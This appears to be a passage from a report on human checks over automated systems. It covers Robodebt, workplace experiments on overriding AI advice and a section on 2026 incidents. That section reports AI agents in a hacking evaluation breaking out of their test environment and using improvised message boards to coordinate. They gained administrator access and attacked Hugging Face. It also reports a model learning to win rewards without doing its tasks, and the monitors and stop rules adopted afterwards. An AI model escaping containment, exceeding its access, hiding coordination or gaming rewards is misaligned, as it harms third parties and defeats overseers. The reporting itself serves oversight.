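Aegis was also involved in a disaster in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending towards the ship as if to attack. More human control would not have helped there, because the crew made the error. CSET also warns that mishaps can happen even when an organisation succeeds in countering automation bias.

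There were too few accidents, and too many differences between the two systems, for the comparison to measure the effect of culture. But the official findings on the Tornado do support the narrower point that an organisation can train people to trust a system so thoroughly that waiting seems like a mistake. In this case, waiting was the one thing that would probably have saved the aircraft.

### Robodebt and the doubts that went nowhere

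Officials in Australia had almost five years to stop the Robodebt welfare debt scheme, while the Patriot crew had a minute to decide. Robodebt used rule-based automation, not machine learning. Its central rule was simple enough for staff to check by hand, and several people saw what was wrong with it.

The rule took a person's annual income from tax records and, if they supplied no further details, spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging her annual income of A$13,000 made it look as if she had earned A$500 every fortnight, even when she had no job, so she could be accused of overclaiming although she had been fully entitled to the money.

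The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, traced early doubts to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers and policy staff there advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, went ahead. The proposal that ministers considered in 2015 did not mention that the scheme would rely on averaging or that it needed a change in the law.

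Frontline employees raised doubts too. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, saw that the scheme was raising debts from averages without the checks that staff had once made. She told her superiors and, in early 2017, wrote to the head of the department. Senior officials responded but kept the averaging. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it in draft. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when a court case was under way.

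The commission described how far public servants would go to please ministers who wanted savings, and how little interest they took in whether the scheme was legal. It also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. An official who challenged the scheme put at risk a promised budget saving, the minister's public commitment and the reputation of superiors who had approved it.

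The human check on Robodebt failed at a later step than many accounts of automation bias would suggest. Taylor and the lawyers noticed the error and spoke up, so more training in spotting errors would have changed little. None of them had the authority to stop the scheme, and the people who did had strong reasons to let it run.

### AI developers stopping their own systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers had to decide whether to stop their own systems during testing and training. Their staff oversaw AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, rather than reviewing recommendations. But like reviewers, they had to choose between halting a process on incomplete evidence and letting it run.

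In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May, when it observed unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board.

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. They traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and found that the agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required, and it continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they "determined" this, but OpenAI's word is "advised", which leaves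 open who would have made the final decision.

Heavy traffic from the agents then made the software store unavailable late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the store offline. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, after rebuilding the store and fixing the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the incident were not aware that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. The leaders' understanding in July did not include what one team had observed in May or what the on-call staff had worked out in June. The agents soon built a new message board and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

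OpenAI acted much faster after another alert on July 19, 22 days after the alert on which staff had advised against stopping. It investigated and soon halted the active ExploitGym runs. On July 20 it connected the activity with Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all. By July 23 it had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down, although it found and stopped one further version on July 29. Training and use of the model mainly responsible ended on July 25.

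OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Like Toyota's rule, this one stops the process unless somebody resolves the problem in time. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. It is clarifying who may decide to pause, isolate or restart a system, which suggests this was not clear enough before.

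Such a rule removes the need to be certain, but not the pressure to declare a false positive. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) gives some idea of that pressure. Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the models' release on schedule and, according to the employees, added no security measures. Anyone who knew of that exchange would have had reason to hesitate before delaying a test.

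The New York Times saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. A company spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. The article does not connect the emails to the on-call staff's advice on June 27. The article also describes a concern that managers upheld. In late September, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model because its own researchers had raised security concerns.

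METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) offers limited evidence about these decisions because it examines what the agents did, mostly between July 7 and 13, and excludes OpenAI's own investigation process. The investigators at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, say they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

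The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, stopped sooner after noticing a problem. On July 28 its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers during a test of an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier, so a tester would have found a sudden halt easy to justify.

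Anthropic took far longer to detect its incidents. The earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Even staff who feel free to stop a system can't intervene until someone notices the problem.

After the review, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that it also paused higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. A new automated monitor now blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, so stopping the task no longer depends on a human decision.

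Anthropic had stopped work earlier in the year without a public incident prompting it. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to win rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than reviewers could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. These pauses suggest that the company was willing to lose time to check its work, although this is its own account, in which it doesn't identify who first proposed stopping.

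Anthropic's reviewers still let some problems through. In some cases, automated monitors flagged a faulty environment but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, so reviewers will need a better reason to let training continue.

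## What a manager infers from a challenge

The claims officer's manager will form a view of her from one overdue file, whether or not he learns why she held it. Officers who can guess his view will challenge AI recommendations more or less often as a result. The penalties and credits in the worker's model therefore depend partly on how well the manager reasons from very little evidence.

### What one challenge reveals

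In a hypothetical office, 100 officers each handle 100 files. Eighty are careful and challenge 5 per cent of the recommendations they see. The other twenty are reluctant to use the software whatever its merits, and challenge 30 per cent. The manager knows these proportions but not which officers are reluctant, so he starts by giving each a 20 per cent chance of being so.

The careful officers make 400 challenges between them and the reluctant ones make 600. If the manager picks a challenge at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that it came from a reluctant officer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer for one officer and one file:

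chance of reluctance after a challenge = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.60

The manager reached 60 per cent correctly, but if he treats everyone who challenges as reluctant, he will misjudge the officer in 400 of the 1,000 challenges.

A manager can better judge whether a challenge came from a careful or a reluctant officer if he finds out whether it was right. Suppose that careful officers make 400 challenges and are right in 60 per cent of them, while reluctant officers make 600 and are right in 10 per cent. Careful officers then make 240 of the 300 correct challenges, and reluctant officers make 540 of the 700 mistaken ones.

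| What the manager knows about one file | Chance that the officer is reluctant |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| She accepted the recommendation | 16% |
| She challenged it, and he doesn't know who was right | 60% |
| She challenged it and was right | 20% |
| She challenged it and was wrong | 77% |

A correct challenge returns the figure to exactly 20 per cent only because of the numbers in the example. Reluctant officers are six times as likely to challenge, but their challenges are one-sixth as likely to be right, so the two pieces of evidence cancel out.

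An officer who accepts the recommendation still looks slightly better, at 16 per cent, than one who challenges it and is right. A correct challenge can therefore count against her even under a manager who has no stake in the software, if he never learns about the errors she lets through. He often won't learn whether a challenge was right either, and then she stays at 60 per cent.

The manager also needs to know how many files she accepted. If she challenged one recommendation out of ten, the chance that she is reluctant is only 9 per cent, because a reluctant officer would probably have challenged more. He cannot see this if his screen lists only overdue files and not the nine she closed on time. Three challenges in ten would raise the chance to 86 per cent, but if all three proved right, it would fall to 3 per cent.

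Over hundreds of files, counting challenges would separate careful officers from reluctant ones well, provided that everyone received the same mix of work. But if the office gives its hardest claims to its best officers, and the software makes more mistakes on those claims, a careful officer may challenge as often as a reluctant one. A manager who only counts challenges would then wrongly judge some of his best staff to be reluctant.

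### When overriding looks like skill

Overriding an algorithm can also make a worker look good. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who does this to convince his manager that he is worth employing.

The worker has to predict which of two equally likely outcomes will happen, such as whether an investment will succeed. He has a private hunch and sees the algorithm's prediction. A high-skill worker's hunch is more accurate than the algorithm's prediction, while a low-skill worker's is less accurate but still better than a coin toss. The worker knows his own skill, but the manager initially thinks high and low skill are equally likely. She sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's forecast and eventually the outcome, but never the hunch. The worker cares only about how likely she thinks he is to be high-skill, because his future pay depends on it.

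The firm would get the best forecasts if high-skill workers always reported their hunches and low-skill workers always copied the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement can't last. If only high-skill workers overrode the algorithm, a single override would prove that a worker was highly skilled, even if the forecast turned out to be wrong, so low-skill workers would override it too. In the only stable pattern in which forecasts reveal something about skill, high-skill workers always report their hunches, and low-skill workers sometimes override the algorithm when their hunches conflict with it.

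Low-skill workers may override the algorithm nearly every time it conflicts with their own hunch. In Weitzner's numerical example, a low-skill hunch is right 55 per cent of the time, the algorithm 60 per cent and a high-skill hunch 62 per cent, yet low-skill workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5 per cent of conflicts. The resulting forecasts are right 58.5 per cent of the time, about the same as if workers had no algorithm. The algorithm alone would be right 60 per cent of the time, and the firm would reach 61 per cent if everyone used it efficiently.

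Weitzner's formulas show what the low-skill worker gains by overriding the algorithm. When his hunch conflicts with the algorithm, it has only a 45 per cent chance of being right. After a correct decision, the manager's belief that he is high-skill rises to 53.4 per cent if he overrode the algorithm and 52.7 per cent if he followed it. After a mistake, her belief is 46.2 per cent if he overrode it and 45.3 per cent if he followed it. He gets slightly more credit for overriding in both cases, which makes up for being wrong more often.

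Low-skill workers override a less accurate algorithm more often, even where copying it would still give the better forecast. Overriding a weaker algorithm is less likely to be a mistake. High-skill workers also disagree with it more often, so overriding looks more like a sign of skill.

Weitzner considers several remedies, each with a drawback. A long-term wage that didn't depend on performance would remove the worker's reason to show off, but it might attract mainly low-skill applicants. If only the worker could see the algorithm's prediction, the manager couldn't treat an override as a sign of skill, but she would learn less about who was skilled. If the worker had to make his forecast before seeing the prediction, he would report his hunch honestly, but a low-skill worker would lose the benefit of the algorithm.

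The model and the invented office lead to opposite conclusions because they rest on different assumptions about how workers differ. In Weitzner's model, workers differ in the quality of their information, and none of them dislikes the algorithm. The manager wants accurate forecasts and has no stake in getting people to use the software. In the invented office, some officers object to the software itself, and they challenge most often.

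What a manager infers from a challenge therefore depends on the kind of bad worker he has in mind. Suppose that the twenty reluctant officers leave, and the insurer replaces them with twenty who rubber-stamp almost everything, challenging only 1 per cent of recommendations. A single challenge now lowers the chance that the officer who made it belongs to the bad group from 20 to 5 per cent, so the same challenge reassures a manager who is worried about rubber-stamping.

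The two readings also encourage opposite mistakes. Weak workers override too much if managers see overriding as a sign of skill, while careful workers hold back from challenges they should make if managers see it as a sign of reluctance. One company could have both problems. Its investment analysts might override too often to prove that the model can't replace them, and its claims officers might override too rarely because they are afraid of looking obstructive.

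Weitzner's account applies better to the analysts. He says it suits consequential decisions that don't come up too often, such as cash-flow forecasts, because a firm that sees many decisions soon learns how skilled a worker is. The manager in his model also always sees the outcome, whereas the insurer may never learn of a wrongful refusal. Weitzner proves that reputation alone can produce too many overrides, but he doesn't measure how often this happens. The next section covers experiments on how evaluators treat people who use or override AI, which test the model's central assumption more directly.

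### How managers rate employees who challenge

Research on employee voice offers some evidence about how managers react to challenges in general. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compares employees who use challenging voice with those who use supportive voice. Burris defines challenging voice as speaking up to change accepted practices, policies or strategies, addressed to the people who devised them or are in charge of them. Supportive voice is speaking up to preserve those practices, sometimes by defending them against criticism.

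Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises three studies. The first, a field study of 281 restaurants, used data from store managers and their supervisors. People who voiced more challenges tended to receive worse performance ratings, while those who voiced support received better ones. The study can't show that the challenges caused the low ratings, because people who do their jobs badly may also complain more.

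The second study avoided this problem with an experiment. Forty-five business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They rated the challenging employee lower on performance and loyalty, found the message more threatening and said they were less likely to adopt the idea. Differences in actual work couldn't explain the ratings because there was no real employee to assess, though 45 people is a small sample.

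In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates worked out how to supply the new music department of a bookshop chain. Each student had a role, such as retail manager or head of trucking. Leaders again gave lower performance ratings to team members who used challenging voice and were less willing to back their suggestions.

The loyalty ratings are the closest of these measures to the claims officer's concern. Participants inferred an employee's commitment to the organisation from the employee's opinion of a policy. In UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009), Burris described a similar result from a working-paper version, saying that people saw challengers as less competent, less dedicated and more threatening.

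None of this research concerned AI, and the officer's challenge is narrower than the ones Burris studied because she questioned one refusal, not the insurer's policy of using the software. Burris's findings apply to her mainly if her manager takes the held file as a criticism of the software, which is more likely if the manager chose it or has promised superiors that it will save money.

An employee's relationship with a manager may also affect how the manager responds to a challenge. NC State's *Why do leaders like bootlickers* (2025) describes a field study and an experiment that mostly supported the prediction that leaders feel threatened when employees challenge them and give those employees less autonomy as a result. The researchers also expected leaders to feel less threatened by a challenge from someone who had helped them. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close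 employee manager relationships* reports that leaders were no more open to challenging messages from employees they felt close to, though a different group of researchers had expected them to be.

Later research is more favourable to speaking up than Burris's three studies. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviewed 163 articles on the consequences of constructive voice, which means speaking up to improve how things work. Most of the relevant studies linked voice with better performance ratings. One likely reason for the difference is that Burris compared people who challenge with people who speak up in support, whereas many other studies compare people who speak up more with people who speak up less. An employee who challenges the boss's plan could look better than a silent colleague but worse than one who praises it.

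Burris and his colleagues later studied 335 restaurant general managers for *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*. FIU's *Are you speaking up and being heard* reports that managers generally thought better of employees who spoke up. But employees who thought they spoke up more than their managers thought they did received worse ratings, as Nieberle and Fladerer explain. Such a gap may arise when an officer remembers every doubt she raised about the software but her manager remembers only the late files.

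Nieberle and Fladerer also found that managers feel more threatened when an employee raises an issue in public or goes over their heads. Managers are more willing to support a concern phrased as a question, and less willing to support a warning about harm than a suggestion for improvement. This last finding is a problem for the human check, which is meant to catch what is wrong. But the other findings suggest a way for the officer to raise a problem. She could ask her manager privately whether the software takes hospital letters into account, rather than announce at a meeting that it doesn't.

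### Who gets to call it resistance

When a manager decides that an officer is reluctant, his judgement may reflect his own part in the dispute as well as hers. Ford, Ford and D'Amelio (2008) argue that resistance is partly an account that change agents, the people who lead a change, give of other people's behaviour. A change agent who expects resistance is more likely to interpret questions and delays as resistance.

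The manager in the invented office knew that reluctant officers challenge 30 per cent of recommendations. A real manager has to estimate that rate from officers he has already judged reluctant. If he judged them reluctant because they challenged a lot, his experience will confirm that reluctant officers challenge a lot, even if he was wrong about all of them.

Ford and colleagues describe how change agents provoke resistance, for example by breaking promises, explaining a change badly or hiding its drawbacks. An insurer might promise its officers that they will always have the final say over the software's recommendations, then give them a weekly target that leaves no time to use it. If the officers begin to distrust the software, it is partly because the insurer broke its promise.

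Resistance may also be useful. People who object keep a change under discussion, show that they have thought about it, and may find faults that its supporters missed. This argument is conceptual, so there is no estimate of how often managers mislabel careful people. But the manager's starting figures may already contain this error, and better arithmetic wouldn't remove it.

The sociologist Everett Rogers identified a related problem in research on new technology. In later editions of *Diffusion of Innovations*, a standard work first published in 1962, he criticised the field for its pro-innovation bias, the assumption that everyone in a group should adopt an innovation quickly and without modifying it. Rogers traced the bias partly to funding, since organisations that wanted to promote an innovation often paid for the research. Successful innovations also leave more for researchers to study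 than failed ones.

The assumption that people shouldn't modify an innovation matters most for the human check. An officer who uses the software every day but overrides it on late reports has adopted it and adjusted how she uses it to allow for a weakness she has found. From a pro-innovation point of view, that counts as incomplete adoption. Rogers also warned that researchers tend to blame individuals for problems in the system around them. That mistake is easy to make when the only visible sign of faulty software is an officer with too many late files.

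Some resistance is real, however, and it can be expensive. In the invented office, a careful officer challenges five recommendations in 100 files and a reluctant officer challenges 30, but each is right about only three. As in the earlier example, a check costs £60 and avoids a £600 loss when it finds an error. Both officers' checks therefore avoid £1,800 in losses, but the careful officer's cost £300 and the reluctant officer's cost £1,800. The insurer gains nothing from the reluctant officer's checks, and 27 customers wait unnecessarily. If she overrides the recommendations without checking, she replaces 27 sound ones with worse decisions.

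Resistance can also disrupt much more than one office. *Confronting and alleviating AI resistance in the workplace*, a review by Golgeci and colleagues, cites the October 2024 dockworkers' strike, which interrupted shipping along the East and Gulf Coasts of the United States. The dockworkers' union wanted a complete ban on automating cranes, gates and container vehicles. Pay was also in dispute, so automation explains only part of the disruption. The dockworkers had an obvious interest in keeping their jobs, but this is still a clear case of reluctance to adopt, because a complete ban would exclude even machines that worked well.

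### "Resistance" and "sabotage" in current writing

Golgeci and colleagues define AI resistance as employees' refusal or unwillingness to engage with, adopt and work with AI systems, and say that it consists of fear, inefficacy (feeling unable to use the technology) and antipathy. This definition fits the dockworkers better than the claims officer. She works with the system all day and refuses only to send one letter, so by this definition alone she isn't resisting AI.

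The rest of their framework makes the boundary less clear. They include scepticism and distrust under antipathy. They treat mistrust as one way employees confront their own resistance, and list doubts about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness among its sources. They suggest that such mistrust tends to come more from gut feeling than from experience. An officer who doubts the software because she has seen it overlook three hospital letters could therefore fall into the same category as a colleague who has never used it. Their examples of resistance to AI are also broad, and include street protests by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI.

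Golgeci and colleagues point towards a distinction in one passage, where they advise managers to learn the specifics of workers' objections and re-examine the software to make sure it addresses them. They also say that reflecting on a technology's good and bad sides is a necessary part of working with it. That would help the officer, but in the same discussion they say that employees "must fully trust AI's benevolence, ability, and utility" to work with it effectively. Full trust would be a fault in a human check, because it would leave the officer no reason to open the hospital letter.

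The review aims to explain how organisations can reduce resistance, and its remedies include persuasion and making AI systems seem more human. These remedies may be reasonable when the technology is good and the fears are mistaken. But neither helps a manager find out whether a particular objection is correct, and making a system seem more human could make its bad recommendations easier to accept.

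Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reports on a 2026 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. They questioned 2,400 knowledge workers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, half of them senior executives. Among employees, 29 per cent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, as did 44 per cent of those in Generation Z.

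The acts that the survey counted as sabotage have little in common:

- entering confidential company information into public AI tools
- using AI tools that the company hasn't approved
- refusing to use AI tools
- tampering with performance reviews, or deliberately producing poor work, to make AI look less effective

Someone who uses an unapproved AI tool may be breaking the rules, but she is hardly reluctant to adopt AI. She may be too keen on it to wait for the company's version. Deliberately producing poor work is sabotage in the ordinary sense. Refusal is the only act on the list that matches reluctance to adopt AI, and even then there can be a good reason to refuse, such as a known security problem. Because the 29 per cent covers all of these acts together, a manager can't tell from it how many employees refuse to use AI.

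The acts Angelo lists do not include questioning an AI system's output while continuing to use it. People also gave many reasons for their sabotage other than hostility to the technology. Thirty per cent said they feared losing their jobs, 28 per cent were concerned about security and 26 per cent blamed a badly executed company strategy. The last two could be fair criticisms, and an employer with an insecure tool or a bad plan would want to hear them.

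The headline figure could still affect how a manager sees the claims officer. Suppose he reads that 44 per cent of young employees sabotage AI and takes this as the share who are reluctant. If the rates of challenge are the same as before, one held file would make him 83 per cent sure, rather than 60 per cent, that a young officer was reluctant. The consequences could be serious, since 60 per cent of the executives in the survey said they were considering dismissing employees who refuse to adopt AI, and 77 per cent said those who refuse to become proficient in it won't be considered for promotion.

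## Experiments on whether evaluators reward following or overriding

Managers can be expected to reward an override if they take it as a sign of skill, as in Weitzner's model, and to punish it if they take it as a sign of reluctance. In experiments, managers in a laboratory paid people less for overriding an AI system's recommendations, while evaluators on a freelance marketplace gave people lower scores for changing their answers to match the AI's. The evidence for a penalty on overriding rests on a press release and is much less detailed than the evidence for a penalty on following.

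### Lower bonuses for overriding the AI

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, researchers at two German business schools, gave some participants an AI recommendation that they could follow or override. According to a press release distributed by ResponseSource, managers then set each decision-maker's bonus. Some managers could see all the recommendations, some only one and some none. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions*, an article by the release's press contact, adds that managers evaluated the outcomes before adjusting the bonuses.

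Managers paid lower bonuses to people who overrode the AI, even when the override led to a better decision and a better outcome. Fear of this penalty made people follow the AI against their own judgement, and their decisions got worse.

The release contains no numbers, so the number of participants and the size of the bonus penalty are unclear. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025), published in January, is news coverage of the same finding, not a second experiment. The release also presents the result as evidence that many organisations rely too much on AI, which a laboratory experiment can't establish.

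The release also doesn't compare the managers who saw the recommendations with those who didn't. A manager who saw no recommendation couldn't have known that anyone had overridden it. If only the managers who saw the recommendations cut bonuses, the visible disagreement with the AI would explain the penalty. If all of them did, something else about the decisions would have to explain it, such as how risky they looked.

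The finding that overriders earned less even when they were right could also mean two different things. In an invented bonus scheme, the claims officer earns these amounts:

| | She proves right | She proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed the AI | £100 | £40 |
| She overrode it | £80 | £10 |

Suppose that either the officer or the AI is right about a claim, and let q be the probability that the officer is right. Overriding earns her 80q + 10(1 − q) on average, and following earns her 40q + 100(1 − q). Overriding pays better when q is above 9/13, or about 0.69. Without the penalty the threshold would be 0.50, so the scheme deters her from overriding when she is only moderately confident. If she is certain that the AI is wrong, she still earns more by overriding it (£80) than by following it (£40).

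Now suppose that a correct override earns only £30. An officer who follows advice she knows is wrong gets £40, so she never earns more by overriding, however confident she is. Under both schemes she earns less for a correct override than for correctly following the AI, and the press release is compatible with either. A company with the first scheme would lose some useful overrides, and one with the second would lose them all unless officers were willing to give up money to make the right decision.

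### When evaluators can see who follows the AI

Following an AI system can also make a worker look bad, because she may seem to add nothing of her own. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether worrying about this changes how people work. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork. They believed they were working for a company, BuildingAI, which paid them $10 for about half an hour's work. The company would invite 30 per cent of them back to do the same work for $20, guided by scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. One worker later withdrew their data, leaving 449.

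Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After choosing a category, the worker saw the AI's choice. If the two differed, the worker had to either keep the original answer or switch to the AI's. Workers knew that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time and that it sometimes misclassified images that people find easy.

Almog measured reliance on the AI as the share of images on which a worker switched to its answer. Agreeing with the AI from the start didn't count. He assigned workers at random to three conditions, which differed in what the HR specialist would know:

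- In the private condition, the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct.
- In the public condition, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- In the public condition with information, the specialist saw the same two figures, and workers learned that the company had assured the specialist of every candidate's good track record.

Workers knew which condition they were in and that the specialist had been told to score people on how accurate they would be if they repeated the task with the same AI. Workers who took those instructions at face value could get a good score simply by switching to the AI's answer whenever the AI was more likely to be right.

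Workers whose reliance was visible switched less often and made more mistakes. The two public conditions produced nearly identical results, so the table combines them.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, where the two answers differed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
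| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Time spent on the first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds |

When workers disagreed with the AI, they therefore overrode it 44 per cent of the time if the specialist could see their reliance and 36 per cent of the time if not. Those whose reliance was visible may have tried harder on their first answers, since they took about two seconds longer, but those answers were not significantly more accurate.

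Most of the additional overrides were mistakes. For every 100 images, workers switched to the AI's answer 4.3 fewer times and got 2.7 fewer answers right, a loss of more than six correct answers for every ten switches they didn't make. If those missing switches explain the whole fall in accuracy, fewer than one in five of the extra overrides corrected the AI.

Almog also checked whether workers whose reliance on the AI was visible had become choosier about which recommendations to accept. In a simulation, he reversed a random 14 per cent of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. This reduced their average gain from the AI's help from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 20.3 points among workers whose reliance was visible. The visible group's extra overrides were therefore about as useful as random ones.

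The AI alone was more accurate than any worker alone, but some workers beat its 85 per cent accuracy when they had its help. The share of workers who did so was 24.7 per cent when their reliance on the AI was hidden and 18.5 per cent when it was visible. An organisation would most want these workers as a human check, because they accept good recommendations and still catch some of the bad ones.

The reassurance about track records made no difference. Almog had expected it to reduce the effect, because an evaluator who already knows that a worker is good has less to learn from how often she switches. Some workers later said that it had raised the specialist's expectations, so they had tried to meet them by using the AI less. A manager who tells an officer that he has complete faith in her judgement might unintentionally discourage her from using the AI in the same way.

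### Wanting to look confident

Almog also wanted to know what workers thought heavy reliance on the AI would reveal about them. After the task, he told them that BuildingAI would leave feedback on their public Upwork profiles, where future employers could read it. Each worker could choose one sentence to include, praising either their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement.

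Workers in the two public conditions also learned that the feedback would show whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. They could use the sentence to counter any bad impression this might give. Almog compared the choices in the public and private conditions to see which bad impression workers were trying to correct. Because the sentence would appear on a real profile, workers had a reason to choose the one they actually wanted.

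| Sentence chosen | Feedback without AI reliance | Feedback with AI reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Effort remained the most popular choice, but the share choosing confidence more than doubled. Similarly, 284 workers in a later questionnaire ranked confidence as the least important of the three traits to show employers in general, but the most important when the work involved AI.

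The instructions may have influenced the choice, because Almog reminded workers in the public conditions that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers and that the sentence could help address that concern. The reminder came after the images, so it can't explain why workers had switched less. In the end, the feedback left out AI reliance because about 30 per cent of workers objected to including it.

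A worker who keeps her first answer in order to look confident isn't challenging the AI carefully, because she has seen nothing in the image that suggests she is right. Her confidence may still seem useful in a human check. In a claims office, her manager would see an officer who is willing to disagree with the software, and would find out that she was usually wrong only if he saw the outcomes.

### How heavily evaluators penalised reliance

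The changes in switching show what workers expected the HR specialist to punish. To find out how people actually score others, Almog asked 93 returning workers to take the specialist's place. Each scored 20 real profiles of other returning workers from 0 to 100. The profiles showed a worker's accuracy rate and rate of switching to the AI's answer.

Almog paired each evaluator with one of the workers they had scored, and workers they had ranked highly were more likely to be chosen. The evaluator earned $0.25 for every image that this partner got right in the next session, and so had no financial reason to care how the partner arrived at an answer.

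On average, each extra percentage point of accuracy added one point to a worker's score, while each extra percentage point of reliance subtracted 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. With those weights, a worker who was right on 80 per cent of images and switched on 10 per cent would score about four points higher than one who was right on 90 per cent and switched on 50 per cent.

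The pattern held for most evaluators. Reliance had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of the 93, and 69 of those 70 gave lower scores for it.

Almog uses a simple model to show how such a penalty changes a worker's decision. Let κ be the chance that the AI is right, and p the worker's confidence in her own answer. If the evaluator cares only about accuracy, the worker should switch to the AI's answer whenever p is below κ. If the evaluator also deducts λ, measured in units of accuracy, for each unit of reliance, the worker should switch only when p is below κ − λ.

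The threshold is 0.49 when the AI's accuracy is 0.85 and the evaluators' average penalty is 0.36. A worker who expected that penalty would keep her own answer if she was at least 49 per cent sure of it, even though the AI has an 85 per cent chance of being right in the model. The extra loss in McLaughlin and Spiess's model has the opposite effect, because it makes the claims officer need more certainty before she overrides a recommendation.

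Evaluators may have had some reason to mark workers down for relying on the AI. If two workers finish with the same accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more images right unaided, and an evaluator might prefer her for that reason. But the next session used the same AI, so this preference would earn the evaluator money only if workers who had relied on the AI more then did worse than equally accurate workers who had relied on it less.

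The evaluators were also unusual in that all of them had worked in one of the public conditions, so they had already read that heavy reliance might worry employers. Some may have remembered this when scoring others. They saw only two numbers for each worker, which made the rate of switching hard to ignore. A manager with a full personnel file might give it less weight. Still, the evaluators' strictness is notable because they had recently been evaluated in this way themselves.

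### The same behaviour with no job at stake

Freelancers who hope for another contract have a practical reason to care what an evaluator thinks. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) ran an experiment in which participants had no such reason. He gave the same kind of image task to 220 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. They earned $7, plus $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct.

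Everyone then had to join a video call of no more than two minutes to hear whether they had won the bonus. Half of the participants also knew in advance that the caller would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The caller, Almog, had no influence over their pay. Participants only had to listen, and could expect never to meet him again.

Participants who expected the review switched on 39.5 per cent of images, compared with 44 per cent in the other group. Their final accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower (78.2 against 80.9 per cent), the same difference as among the freelancers. The call took place after the task, so only expecting it can have changed their answers.

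Of the 110 participants who expected a review, 42 said beforehand that they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 of the 110 who didn't expect one. Fewer of them also strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI (38, compared with 55). Some participants therefore seem to have known that they were turning down good advice.

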